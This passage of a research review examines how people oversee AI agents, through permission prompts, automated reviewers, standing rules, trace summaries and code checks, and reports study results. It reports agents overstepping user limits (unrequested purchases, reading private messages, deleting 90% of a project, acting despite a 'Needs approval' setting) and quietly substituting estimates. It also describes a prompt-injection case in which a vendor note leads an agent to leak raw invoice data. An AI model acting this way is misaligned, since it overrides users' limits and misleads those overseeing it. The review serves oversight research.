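Anthropic's response, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is to stop asking people about most actions. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. A language model checks most other actions, such as running commands, in two stages. It quickly flags any that might be dangerous, then reasons about the flagged actions more slowly and decides which to block. After a block, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. It goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

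The second check greatly reduces false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

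In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The company called the switch "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The later tester study suggests that few people review so carefully, which supports the switch.

If the 0.4% false-alarm rate also applied to the tester study, the reviewer's 89% detection rate would correspond to a d′ of about 3.9, far above anything people achieved in these experiments. But the reviewer does much worse when the danger isn't obvious. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on requests that deliberately left limits unstated, such as one to delete old files without saying whose. Claude Code's reviewer allowed 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%)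 and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%), a d′ of only about 0.2.

That test was hard on the reviewers because they often lacked the information they needed. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a restriction that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added the missing restrictions to the requests, the reviewers made far fewer mistakes of both kinds. The person who wrote a request may know such restrictions without having stated them. This is the best argument for keeping a person involved, but that knowledge helps only if the person reads the prompt.

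Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This difference can't show that manual approval caused more harm, because users chose the mode themselves and may prefer manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends it for important changes to live systems.

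An automated reviewer could also make the remaining human checks easier by removing most of the harmless prompts. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the reviewer has the error rates in the table. It would block about 40 safe actions and eight dangerous ones. If it passed these to a person, that person would see about 48 prompts, one in six of them dangerous, instead of 10,000 prompts, one in 1,000 of them dangerous. The other two dangerous actions would run without anyone seeing them.

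### Designing the work around human attention

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi start from the same evidence of fatigue but want to change the conditions under which people review. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), they argue that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skill it requires. The argument goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. The more reliably a machine works, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for its rare failures.

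Several of their proposals would reduce the number of prompts. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so that a person judges related actions at once. Like a checkpoint after an action, this review would come too late to prevent the actions. The agent could also act without approval within fixed limits, which would save people's attention for decisions that require judgment. They also propose automated checks to supplement human review.

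Other proposals would have employers enforce breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks and regularly have them do the work without AI. Employers could also assign the review to someone who doesn't benefit when the agent finishes quickly. Developers normally answer the permission prompts for their own work, so every refusal delays that work.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output. If a reviewer misses them, the employer could respond with a break or more training. Besides measuring attention, planted errors might help reviewers catch rare errors. In a 2007 study by Wolfe and others, short retraining periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a good threshold when targets became rare again.

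Planted errors measure good reviewers better than poor ones. Someone who normally catches 90% of errors will miss two in a row only 1% of the time, so two misses are a clear warning. Someone who catches 17% will miss five in a row 39% of the time, compared with 77% for someone who catches 5%. An employer can't reliably tell these two people apart with a few planted errors, but could pool the results of a whole team. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

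Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired person's click counts as evidence that the action was good, and agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* makes a similar point about tools that predict a user's preferences from past approvals. The risk is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues offer no measurements of it in deployed agents.

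One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions while a long task is still running. Anthropic's usage data suggest that people do adapt, by interrupting more often but also by letting more sessions run without any approval.

The paper argues for a programme but doesn't test it. The tester study gives some reason to doubt that rest alone would be enough. Even early in a session, testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands. If fatigue caused the later fall in refusals, breaks might at best bring people back to that level. Raising the rate well above that would take something else, such as higher stakes, fewer harmless prompts or prompts that make the danger easier to see.

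## What an approval request shows, and rules set in advance

A permission prompt normally describes a single action, but whether that action is acceptable can depend on what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains malicious instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

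Nothing in this request looks wrong. The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. In the tester study, people approved dangerous commands that were visible on the screen. Here even a careful reader could approve the request, because the evidence against it is in an earlier step and in the user's original instruction.

### Four versions of the same request

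Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would help. Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each judged 12 requests from an agent that was handling email, documents or purchasing. Six of the 12 requests broke the user's limits. Some violations were visible in the request itself, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, while others depended on earlier steps, as in the invoice example. Each group of 20 people saw one version of the prompt:

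- a short description of the action, as in a conventional prompt;
- the description plus the exact details of the action, such as the file and the recipient;
- those details plus the user's original limits and a log of what the agent had done, in time order;
- the same facts as in the log version, joined in a statement of what the action would do.

In the invoice example, the statement appeared directly above the approve and deny buttons. It began "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and added that the agent would send it to the approved auditor. The screen also highlighted the logged events behind the statement, which came from a program that tracked what each file was made from, and people could open those events to check them. The statement didn't mention that the action broke the user's limits, so people had to compare the two themselves.

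The table gives the results for each version. The d′ values are calculated from the pooled counts, with 120 violations and 120 legitimate requests per version.

| Prompt | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | d′ | Median seconds per decision | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 1.26 | 16.3 | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 1.45 | 23.4 | 31.6 |
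| Limits and event log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 1.60 | 38.6 | 44.3 |
| Statement of consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 1.77 | 33.2 | 43.0 |

With the short description, for example, people refused 54 of 120 violations and 10 of 120 legitimate requests, so d′ is z(0.45) − z(0.083) = −0.13 + 1.38 ≈ 1.26 (calculated from unrounded values). With the statement, d′ is z(0.758) − z(0.142) = 0.70 + 1.07 = 1.77.

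From the top of the table to the bottom, people got better at telling violations from legitimate requests, but they also became readier to refuse requests in general. Between the short description and the statement, the criterion c fell from 0.75 to 0.19, and the share of violations approved fell from 55% to 24%. If people who saw the statement had refused legitimate requests as rarely as those who saw the short description, the usual bell-curve model predicts that they would have approved about 35% of violations. By that estimate, roughly two-thirds of the fall in approvals reflects better discrimination and the rest reflects greater caution.

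That split is rough because, even if all the decisions were independent, the rise in d′ from 1.26 to 1.77 would have a margin of error of about 0.54, slightly more than the rise. The fall in approved violations is much too large to be due to chance, but the data can't establish how much of it came from skill.

### Adding facts and organizing them

The order of the four versions separates two ways of improving a prompt, adding information and reorganizing it. The first three differ in how much information they contain, while the last contains the same facts as the event log but organizes them differently.

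Most of the improvement came with the added information. Approved violations fell from 66 to 39 when the prompt gained details, limits and a log, and from 39 to 29 when the statement connected the facts. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated the second reduction at 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. (Under the statistical model, the true value has a 95% chance of being in this range.) Because the range includes zero, the experiment doesn't establish that organizing the facts helped.

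The researchers also didn't preregister the analysis (commit to it publicly before collecting the data), and they call it exploratory. People who saw the statement answered more comprehension questions correctly than those who saw the log (81.7% against 76.7%), but the interval for that difference includes zero too. People who saw the statement also decided about five seconds faster, and the interval for that difference only just excludes zero. All the differences except the small one in legitimate approvals favour the statement, so it is worth testing on more people.

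The table makes the benefit of the added information look clearer than it is. The first two versions didn't display the user's limits, so people had to decide whether an action was forbidden without seeing what the user had forbidden, though a real user who had typed "summary totals only" ten minutes earlier might remember it. The third version added the limits and the log together, and nobody saw one without the other, so the log may have contributed a lot or very little.

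"The same facts" also needs a qualification. Some workflows had 12 steps, and the statement picked out the ones that mattered. Selecting those steps is most of the work of reading a log, so the statement makes checking easier, as intended, but only helps if the selection is right. In the study the statements were meant to be correct. If a statement left out the raw invoice rows, people who had learned to rely on it might miss a violation they would have found in the log. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say the next study should test deliberately wrong or incomplete statements.

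The statement also didn't help people catch violations that depended on a connection running through several steps, where it should have been most useful. People approved 7 of 30 of these with the statement, the same as with the log. The statement did better on long workflows overall, where people approved 13 of 60 violations, compared with 20 of 60 with the log. These groups are small and overlap, so the contrast may be due to chance. But a sentence or two may also be too short to explain how data passed from one file to another and then to a third.

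### The price of a fuller prompt

People took about twice as long to answer the informative prompts as the conventional one, and found them considerably more demanding. At the median times, 100 requests would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the statement of consequence. A developer who answers that many in a day would probably start to skim.

The study's design also favors the prompts, because half of all requests were violations. If only 10 in 1,000 were, people who refused requests at the same rates as those who saw the statement would turn down about 140 legitimate requests to stop seven or eight violations, and hardly anyone would put up with that for long. If they became less cautious and refused only 3% of legitimate requests, the d′ values in the table imply that they would catch about 46% of violations with the statement and 27% with the short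 description. The statement would still be worth having, but people would catch far less than the 76% they caught with it in the study. These estimates also assume that people stay attentive, and in the tester study refusals declined over a session.

### What current products show

Most agents in use ask for approval with much less information than this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a survey published in May 2026, examined 21 production systems and found that 15 asked people to approve actions while the agent worked. The survey also compared what the prompts contained:

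- Manus, a general-purpose agent, asked whether to allow an action and gave almost no context by default.
- Claude Code displayed the raw text of a command.
- Google's Gemini CLI explained the risk when an agent asked for wider access.
- Claude Code showed the changed lines when an agent wanted to edit a file, and the coding agent Devin did so when its finished changes were up for review.
- GitHub Copilot's agent mode gave a summary that people could expand.

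Prompts to approve plans and file changes showed the most information. Most prompts were for single commands and were typically one line long. These one-line prompts correspond to the first two versions in the experiment, where people approved about half of the violations.

A raw command is exact, but it may reveal little about its effects. In the study of file misuse by Zhong and colleagues, uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 public reports. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains, which the prompt doesn't show.

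Zhong and colleagues propose letting the command run and showing its effects afterwards. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. Both the user and the agent can see which files the agent changed, deleted or renamed. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the harmful changes looked to the agent like part of the job, so the user would have to find them in the final review. YoloFS still requires approval before an agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo the reading of a password. An email to an auditor would need a check beforehand for the same reason.

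*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts also state whether an action can be undone, and how. Some practitioners look at only part of a request; 31.8% said they checked which file it named, and 25.2% focused on the command or title. People who wouldn't read a log might therefore notice a clear label. But the recommendation is based on interviews and a survey, which can't show whether such a label would help people catch more errors.

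### Three ways to supervise a simulated day

Another approach is to settle some decisions before the agent starts, so that it asks fewer questions. Yan compared this with two alternatives in an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, in which it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied the travel plans. The task required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for (overreach), such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

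One group, the 34 people whose results appeared in the discussion of the tester study, approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model let some actions run and asked the person about the rest. The third group set rules at the start for four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information). For each kind, they chose whether the agent should go ahead automatically, ask first or never do it. Actions outside these categories ran without a prompt.

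| | Approve each action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Seconds spent, including writing rules | 142 | 120 | 129 |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with model review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The agent completed most of the required actions in all three groups.

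Assignment to the groups wasn't fully random, because 19 of the 35 people with standing rules joined late, when Yan was recruiting only for that group. But among the 94 people who were randomly assigned, the gap between rules and case-by-case approval was larger, at 25 points.

Rules cut prompts by about 40% compared with approving everything, but after counting the time spent writing them, they saved about 13 seconds, which was not statistically significant. The saving could grow over weeks of use, since people would write the rules once and benefit from them every day.

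### Why the rules blocked so little

The 35 people wrote 140 rules. Of these, 114 were "ask" rules, which didn't decide whether an action was allowed. Another 16 were "never" rules and 10 were "allow" rules. The next table shows how the rules applied to the 245 overreach actions in this group (seven per person).

| Rule | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
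| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| All | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Of the 148 unwanted actions that ran, people had personally approved 133. The rules had let through only 15.

People had a sensible reason to choose "ask". A rule against all spending would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the airport ride the user had requested. Rules against deletion and sending had the same problem, and nobody knew in advance what the agent would try to do. Both actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything the user had requested. Even so, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for that category and only 10 chose "never". In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 61.7% of software practitioners said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data. They may be stricter than Yan's participants, or it may be easier to say "never"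 in a survey than to set a rule.

Yan's data give some support to the second possibility. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an agent to handle two examples in each category. In 22 cases a person gave the same firm answer to both, either "do it automatically" or "never". Only 11 of these answers led to a matching rule. People also changed their minds later, approving 24 of the agent's 56 requests to take overreach actions that they had earlier said it should never take.

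It is less clear why people with standing rules approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about, when the other groups approved less than half. Yan says the study can't identify the reason. These people saw only the requests that their own rules sent to them. Anyone who wrote "never" had removed some requests that they would probably have refused, which raises the approval rate for the rest. This can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of all overreach ran in this group when automatic decisions are included, compared with 40% among people who approved each action.

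Fatigue is an unlikely cause, since people with rules answered far fewer prompts than people who approved each action, and only about one more than people with model review. Perhaps having written "ask" made a request seem more legitimate, because the agent was following the person's own instruction. Testing this guess would require showing people the same requests with and without a rule they had written.

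### Approval of actions that nobody requested

The problem also appeared in the group with model review. The model let eight required actions run and passed all seven overreach actions to the person, so seven of the ten prompts were about something the user hadn't requested. People still approved 46.1% of the overreach. Removing harmless prompts is one of the most promising ways to save attention, but here it didn't make people better at blocking overreach. The experiment is a weak test of the idea because even people asked to approve every action saw seven overreach actions among 18. Removing harmless prompts should matter much more when unwanted actions are rare.

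Approving overreach isn't always a mistake either, since users can choose to accept a helpful suggestion. In the case-by-case approval group, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, the approval rates are 32% for case-by-case approval, 40% for model review and 61% for standing rules, so the call doesn't explain the difference between the groups. The money and messages weren't real, and people might be stricter with their own.

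People didn't notice a difference in protection. The groups with and without rules did not differ reliably in their ratings of control, effort and understanding.

### Rules in practice

Rules and limits are already common. In the survey of production systems, 14 of the 21 let people write policies for the agent, and 16 let them restrict which tools, files or networks it could use. But ordinary users mostly write their rules as plain text, for example in the instruction file that Claude Code reads, and the agent itself interprets them. The agent can therefore break a rule by misreading it or by following malicious instructions instead. Stricter enforcement usually requires a developer or administrator to write the rules in a more technical form.

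Rules in everyday language need something to decide which actions they cover. In Yan's experiment, a researcher sorted the actions by hand. Yan also built a system in which a language model sorts an agent's tools from their descriptions. In a simulated test of "never" rules, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools a rule should have blocked and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Better-written rules would therefore still let through some actions they should block.

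An agent that is set to ask for approval may also not always do so. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but it once created an email draft under that setting without consulting the user. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it, short of uninstalling the app. These products change quickly, so the details may already be out of date.

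Permissions also tend to grow. According to the survey, most systems let people widen an agent's access during a session, but only two offered any way to narrow it. Zhong and colleagues found that rigid rules contributed to 130 of their 290 reports, sometimes because people switched off rules that got in their way. One user disabled deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

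Yan suggests narrower rules as a solution. For example, after a user approves several messages to the same recipient, the system could offer to allow messages to that recipient and keep asking about new ones. Before people choose "ask", it could also show them which kinds of action would require their approval. With narrower rules, more people would probably commit to "allow" or "never", but basing those rules on past approvals is risky because people often approve requests out of habit or haste.

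Narrow rules can also miss violations like the one in the invoice example. A rule that allowed email to the auditor would have let report.csv go out without a prompt. To stop it, the rule would have to cover the file's sources as well as its recipient, and the system would have to track those sources. None of the 21 production systems in the survey let users label data and then used those labels to restrict what the agent could do with it.

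## Checking an agent's finished work

Many people who use agents would rather start a task, do something else and check the result at the end. By then the trace may be too long to read. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh give the example of a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The answer was two city names, but the five agents working on the question exchanged 90 messages, and their log ran to 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading.

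Designers therefore shorten the trace or put a summary on top of it. Either way, they have to decide what a reviewer can do without, before anyone knows where the mistake is.

### The price of aquarium tickets

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser, runs code and handles files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could edit its plans, take over the browser, and read a trace with screenshots.

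One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The family had two adults and children aged 5 and 2, and planned four visits in a year:

saving = 4 × (price of one visit for the family) − price of the passes

Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In the most common mistake, made in six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. If the estimate was $5 too high, the saving would be $20 too high, but the final figure wouldn't look odd.

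The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, although residents could get different prices at the aquarium. Two participants noticed, one because the agent raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching. For a similar question about the Seattle Children's Museum, the agent consistently assumed that the family did live in the state. The museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's website makes visitors tick a box to claim residency, so the agent seems to have taken whichever route was easier.

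The question left open which aquarium price to use, since prices vary from day to day. Of the three people who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. A single dollar figure doesn't show which price the agent used.

On the other tasks, one person ended up with the wrong takeaway order because the trace listed three items added to the cart but the browser showed only two. Half of the ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers were wrong, mostly because the agent hadn't scrolled down to a section whose heading was already on the screen. Some people had doubts but didn't follow them up. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

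### Three shorter displays

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then made three kinds of summary by hand and asked people to judge finished answers with them. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study. The full trace stayed available next to each summary:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions;
- a short written justification of the answer, with citations that opened the relevant screenshots;
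- a list of requirements that the answer had to meet, ticked or unticked, followed by assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum membership didn't need to cover guests.

The counts in the next table follow from the published percentages.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
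| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

This ranking is weak evidence about the displays, because each came with its own three questions, only two of which had wrong answers. The flowchart's wrong answers were about hikes in Yellowstone and files of the dog genome, while the requirements list's were both about gyms, which may have been easier to check. The marking also varied, because the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a response to both wrong answers shown with citations, but to only one of the two shown with each of the other displays.

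People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process made sense. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." But a summary of the process reads much the same whether or not the agent carried out each step properly. "Find the ticket prices, then compare them with the passes" could describe a run in which the agent found the child's price or one in which it made the price up. People had the same difficulty with plans, trusting flawed ones about as often as sound ones.

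Other participants treated the presence of evidence as proof. One explained a mistaken judgment by saying that the display had evidence "for all the criteria that I can think of".

The requirements list left out the agent's process, and some participants found it hard to interpret without knowing what the agent had done. They consulted the full trace eight times with this list, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. On average, participants liked the full trace least of the four options, but the eight who were asked ranked it best for checking an answer.

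### More confidence, but no more errors caught

For the last study, the researchers built the requirements and assumptions into the trace. Clicking on a requirement took people to the text and screenshot behind it. A green check mark meant that the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it was unknown whether the agent had met it, and a red cross meant that something contradicted the requirement.

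Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer. The paper reports averages, from which readers can work out how many wrong answers participants caught and how many right answers they rejected.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
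|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

People caught the same number of errors with both displays. The entire difference in accuracy comes from two correct answers that people rejected when they had the ordinary trace.

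Contrary to the paper's summary, the experiment didn't establish that people found errors faster with the new display. The 41-second difference could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the effect size (Hedges' g = −0.65) was −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero.

The evidence that confidence rose among people who missed an error is slightly stronger (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88), but the interval barely excludes zero. The calculation also treats the 11 misses with each display as if they came from separate groups, although the same 12 people used both displays.

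If the effect is real, a team using the new display can no longer use people's confidence to identify mistaken approvals. With the ordinary trace, people were clearly less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a team could have sent the low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the new display, people were about equally confident in both cases.

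Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed. The marks reflected the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the trace wrongly listed as met still got a green mark. A row of marks looks like the result of an inspection, even though nobody had inspected the work. The experiment can't isolate the marks' effect, because the new display also added the assumptions, the highlighting and the links. Testing that effect would take a version without marks, or one whose marks came from an independent check.

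A list of requirements also does little to help people notice what the agent missed. In this study, the agent named one Apple director when three fitted the question, and on another task it reported that no film met the conditions, although one did. Every participant complained on at least one task that the agent hadn't been thorough enough, and one said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." People often checked the parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

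Many participants used the web to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. 13 out of 24 could also overestimate how many errors people would catch in ordinary use, because several participants said they wouldn't normally make that much effort.

### Errors that show in a diagram

Flowcharts had the worst results of the three summaries, but Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had more success in *From Review to Reuse* with a graph that also showed how data passed between steps. Twenty regular users of agents reviewed finished office tasks, such as screening job applicants or sorting news articles. They always saw the request, the agent's progress and its output. In half of the sessions they could also open the graph, inspect each step's inputs and outputs, and rerun steps.

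In 15 of 23 sessions with the graph, people correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task, compared with 7 of 23 without it. The graph helped most when the error changed its shape.

| Task and error | Right without graph | Right with graph |
|---|---|---|
| News: relevant and irrelevant articles swapped | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Books: one of three lists never written | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Job applicants: fictional place accepted as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
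| Customer reviews: old ones not filtered out | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

In the book task, the graph had two branches instead of three. The graph for the job applicants had no missing branch, because the agent had read each CV and recorded a verdict. Its mistake was a false belief about one place name. This difference may explain why a graph helped here when a flowchart hadn't seemed to in the earlier study, where many errors concerned facts or things the agent had overlooked.

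The news and book errors came from the person's request, which the agent had followed, so a checklist based on that request could mark every item as passed despite the errors. Participants also had a description of the task's purpose, so they could compare the work with that.

Every run in the study contained an error, so some of the improvement could come from general suspicion. People did understand the work better with the graph, recalling 94% of the agent's main steps, compared with 78% without it.

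People were also right more often when they compared one source with another, such as the request with the output. They did this in half of the 46 sessions and were right in 17 of those 23, compared with 5 of the other 23. Part of this gap may exist because people who already suspect a mistake have more reason to compare sources. One participant accepted a wrong result after seeing three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet, without checking further.

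*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of the failed runs it analysed, something in the trace contradicted the error before the failure occurred. In 88% of those cases, no agent did anything about it, so about 63% of failed runs contained a warning that the agents ignored. In the aquarium task, such a warning might be a search that found no child's price, followed by a calculation that used one. A display could put those two steps at the top for the reviewer. However, the analysis covers checks by agents and doesn't establish that people would act on the warning.

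### Code that passes its checks

Programmers can run tests to check an agent's work, which most people using a browser agent can't do. A failed test shows that something is wrong. But when the code has a silent defect, the tests pass because none of them covers the requirement it breaks.

In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people who knew Python complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a silent defect, and in two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to get the checks to pass before handing in their work, and the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

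One task was to merge overlapping classes in a room's timetable. The agent's code used "less than or equal to" where the task needed "less than", so it also merged back-to-back classes, such as one that ended at 10:00 and one that began at 10:00. Testing the code with two clearly overlapping classes would not reveal the defect. Of the 12 people given code with this defect, only one fixed it.

Across all six tasks, people fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate varied from 8% on the timetable task to 75% on a billing task, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. It can't be fairly compared with the rate for visible failures, because a comment told people what had gone wrong and nobody could move on until the checks passed. The published results don't include how often people broke or doubted correct code, so they don't give a d′.

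People seldom realized they had missed something. They rated their confidence for all 43 misses, and 34 of those ratings (79%) were 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first half of the session, confidence averaged 4.12 after a miss and 4.30 after a catch. In the second half, it averaged 3.94 after a miss and 4.22 after a catch.

Programming skill made more difference. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with agents had no detectable effect.

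People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Part of the extra time is a result of finding the defect, because people then had to correct the code and test it again. The difference therefore doesn't show that making everyone stay five minutes longer would lead more of them to fix it. People's ratings of their own thoroughness have the same problem. They averaged 4.14 when people fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't, but people gave them after the task, when those who had found something knew it. A better measure would be how long people had been checking when they first noticed the defect.

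### Where the reviews broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues used the recordings to trace how far each review got. In the billing task, for example, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the error, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, which the code handled correctly. Testing a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would, because the code returned $50 instead of zero. After running such a test, the reviewer still had to realise that the result was wrong and repair the code.

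| How far the review got | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Total | 43 |

In two-thirds of the misses (29 of 43), the reviewer stopped before testing any particular requirement. Reviewers did more than run the compulsory checks in 65 of all 71 reviews, but the extra work was often asking the agent to "check" its own code or rerunning an example that had already passed. This work could easily have left them feeling that they had been careful.

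The boundaries between these stages are approximate. One researcher classified all the messages and test code, and a second classified about a quarter of them and agreed with the first 75% of the time. Both knew where the defect was, which makes the decisive test look more obvious than it would to a reviewer.

Participants fixed 18 of 35 silent defects (51%) in the second half of the session, compared with 10 of 36 (28%) in the first. They made extra checks about equally often in both halves, but more of their tests exposed the defect (20, up from 15), and they more often recognised what they saw as a defect (19 cases, up from 11). Only the gains in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant.

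Between the halves, people had seen how their first three programs performed. One said this "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". The gain after this feedback gives some support to Mitchell and colleagues' proposal to plant known errors, although practice may explain part of it. People's confidence hardly changed, even though they had just learned of their mistakes.

### After a visible failure

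A visible failure might also make people more careful with the work that follows. People fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 cases when a task with correct code came in between.

If this pattern is real, a failure makes people more cautious for only one task, and a single good result reassures them. That would be a problem for anyone supervising a reliable agent, because nearly every silent defect would come after a run of successes.

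The evidence is thin. The 24 cases came from 12 people and the 11 cases from only six, who may have been weaker programmers. The two groups also worked mostly on different defects, with only two of the six tasks appearing in both. The difference was still statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for each task's average difficulty (p = 0.020), but they estimated that difficulty from about 12 attempts per task.

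Overall, people fixed about 40% of silent defects, whether or not they had already met a visible failure. The 50% rate immediately after a failure is only moderately higher, so the contrast depends mostly on the small group with 1 success in 11. Three more successes in that group would have raised its rate to 36%, close to the average.

### Tests written by an AI

Having the AI write more tests could help catch silent defects, but someone then has to judge whether the tests are right. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers could judge assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a stated condition, such as a list being sorted and having no duplicates, is false. Half of the assertions were wrong, in that they would reject some correct results.

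The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, which is low for people working in their own field. They were about equally confident in both kinds of judgment (around 4 out of 5).

Some assertions came with a written comment explaining what they checked. Like the explanations shown beside single recommendations, the comments did not improve people's judgments overall. Inaccurate or incomplete comments led to worse judgments than accurate ones. They also made people more confident than having no comment (an average of 4.25 compared with 3.99).

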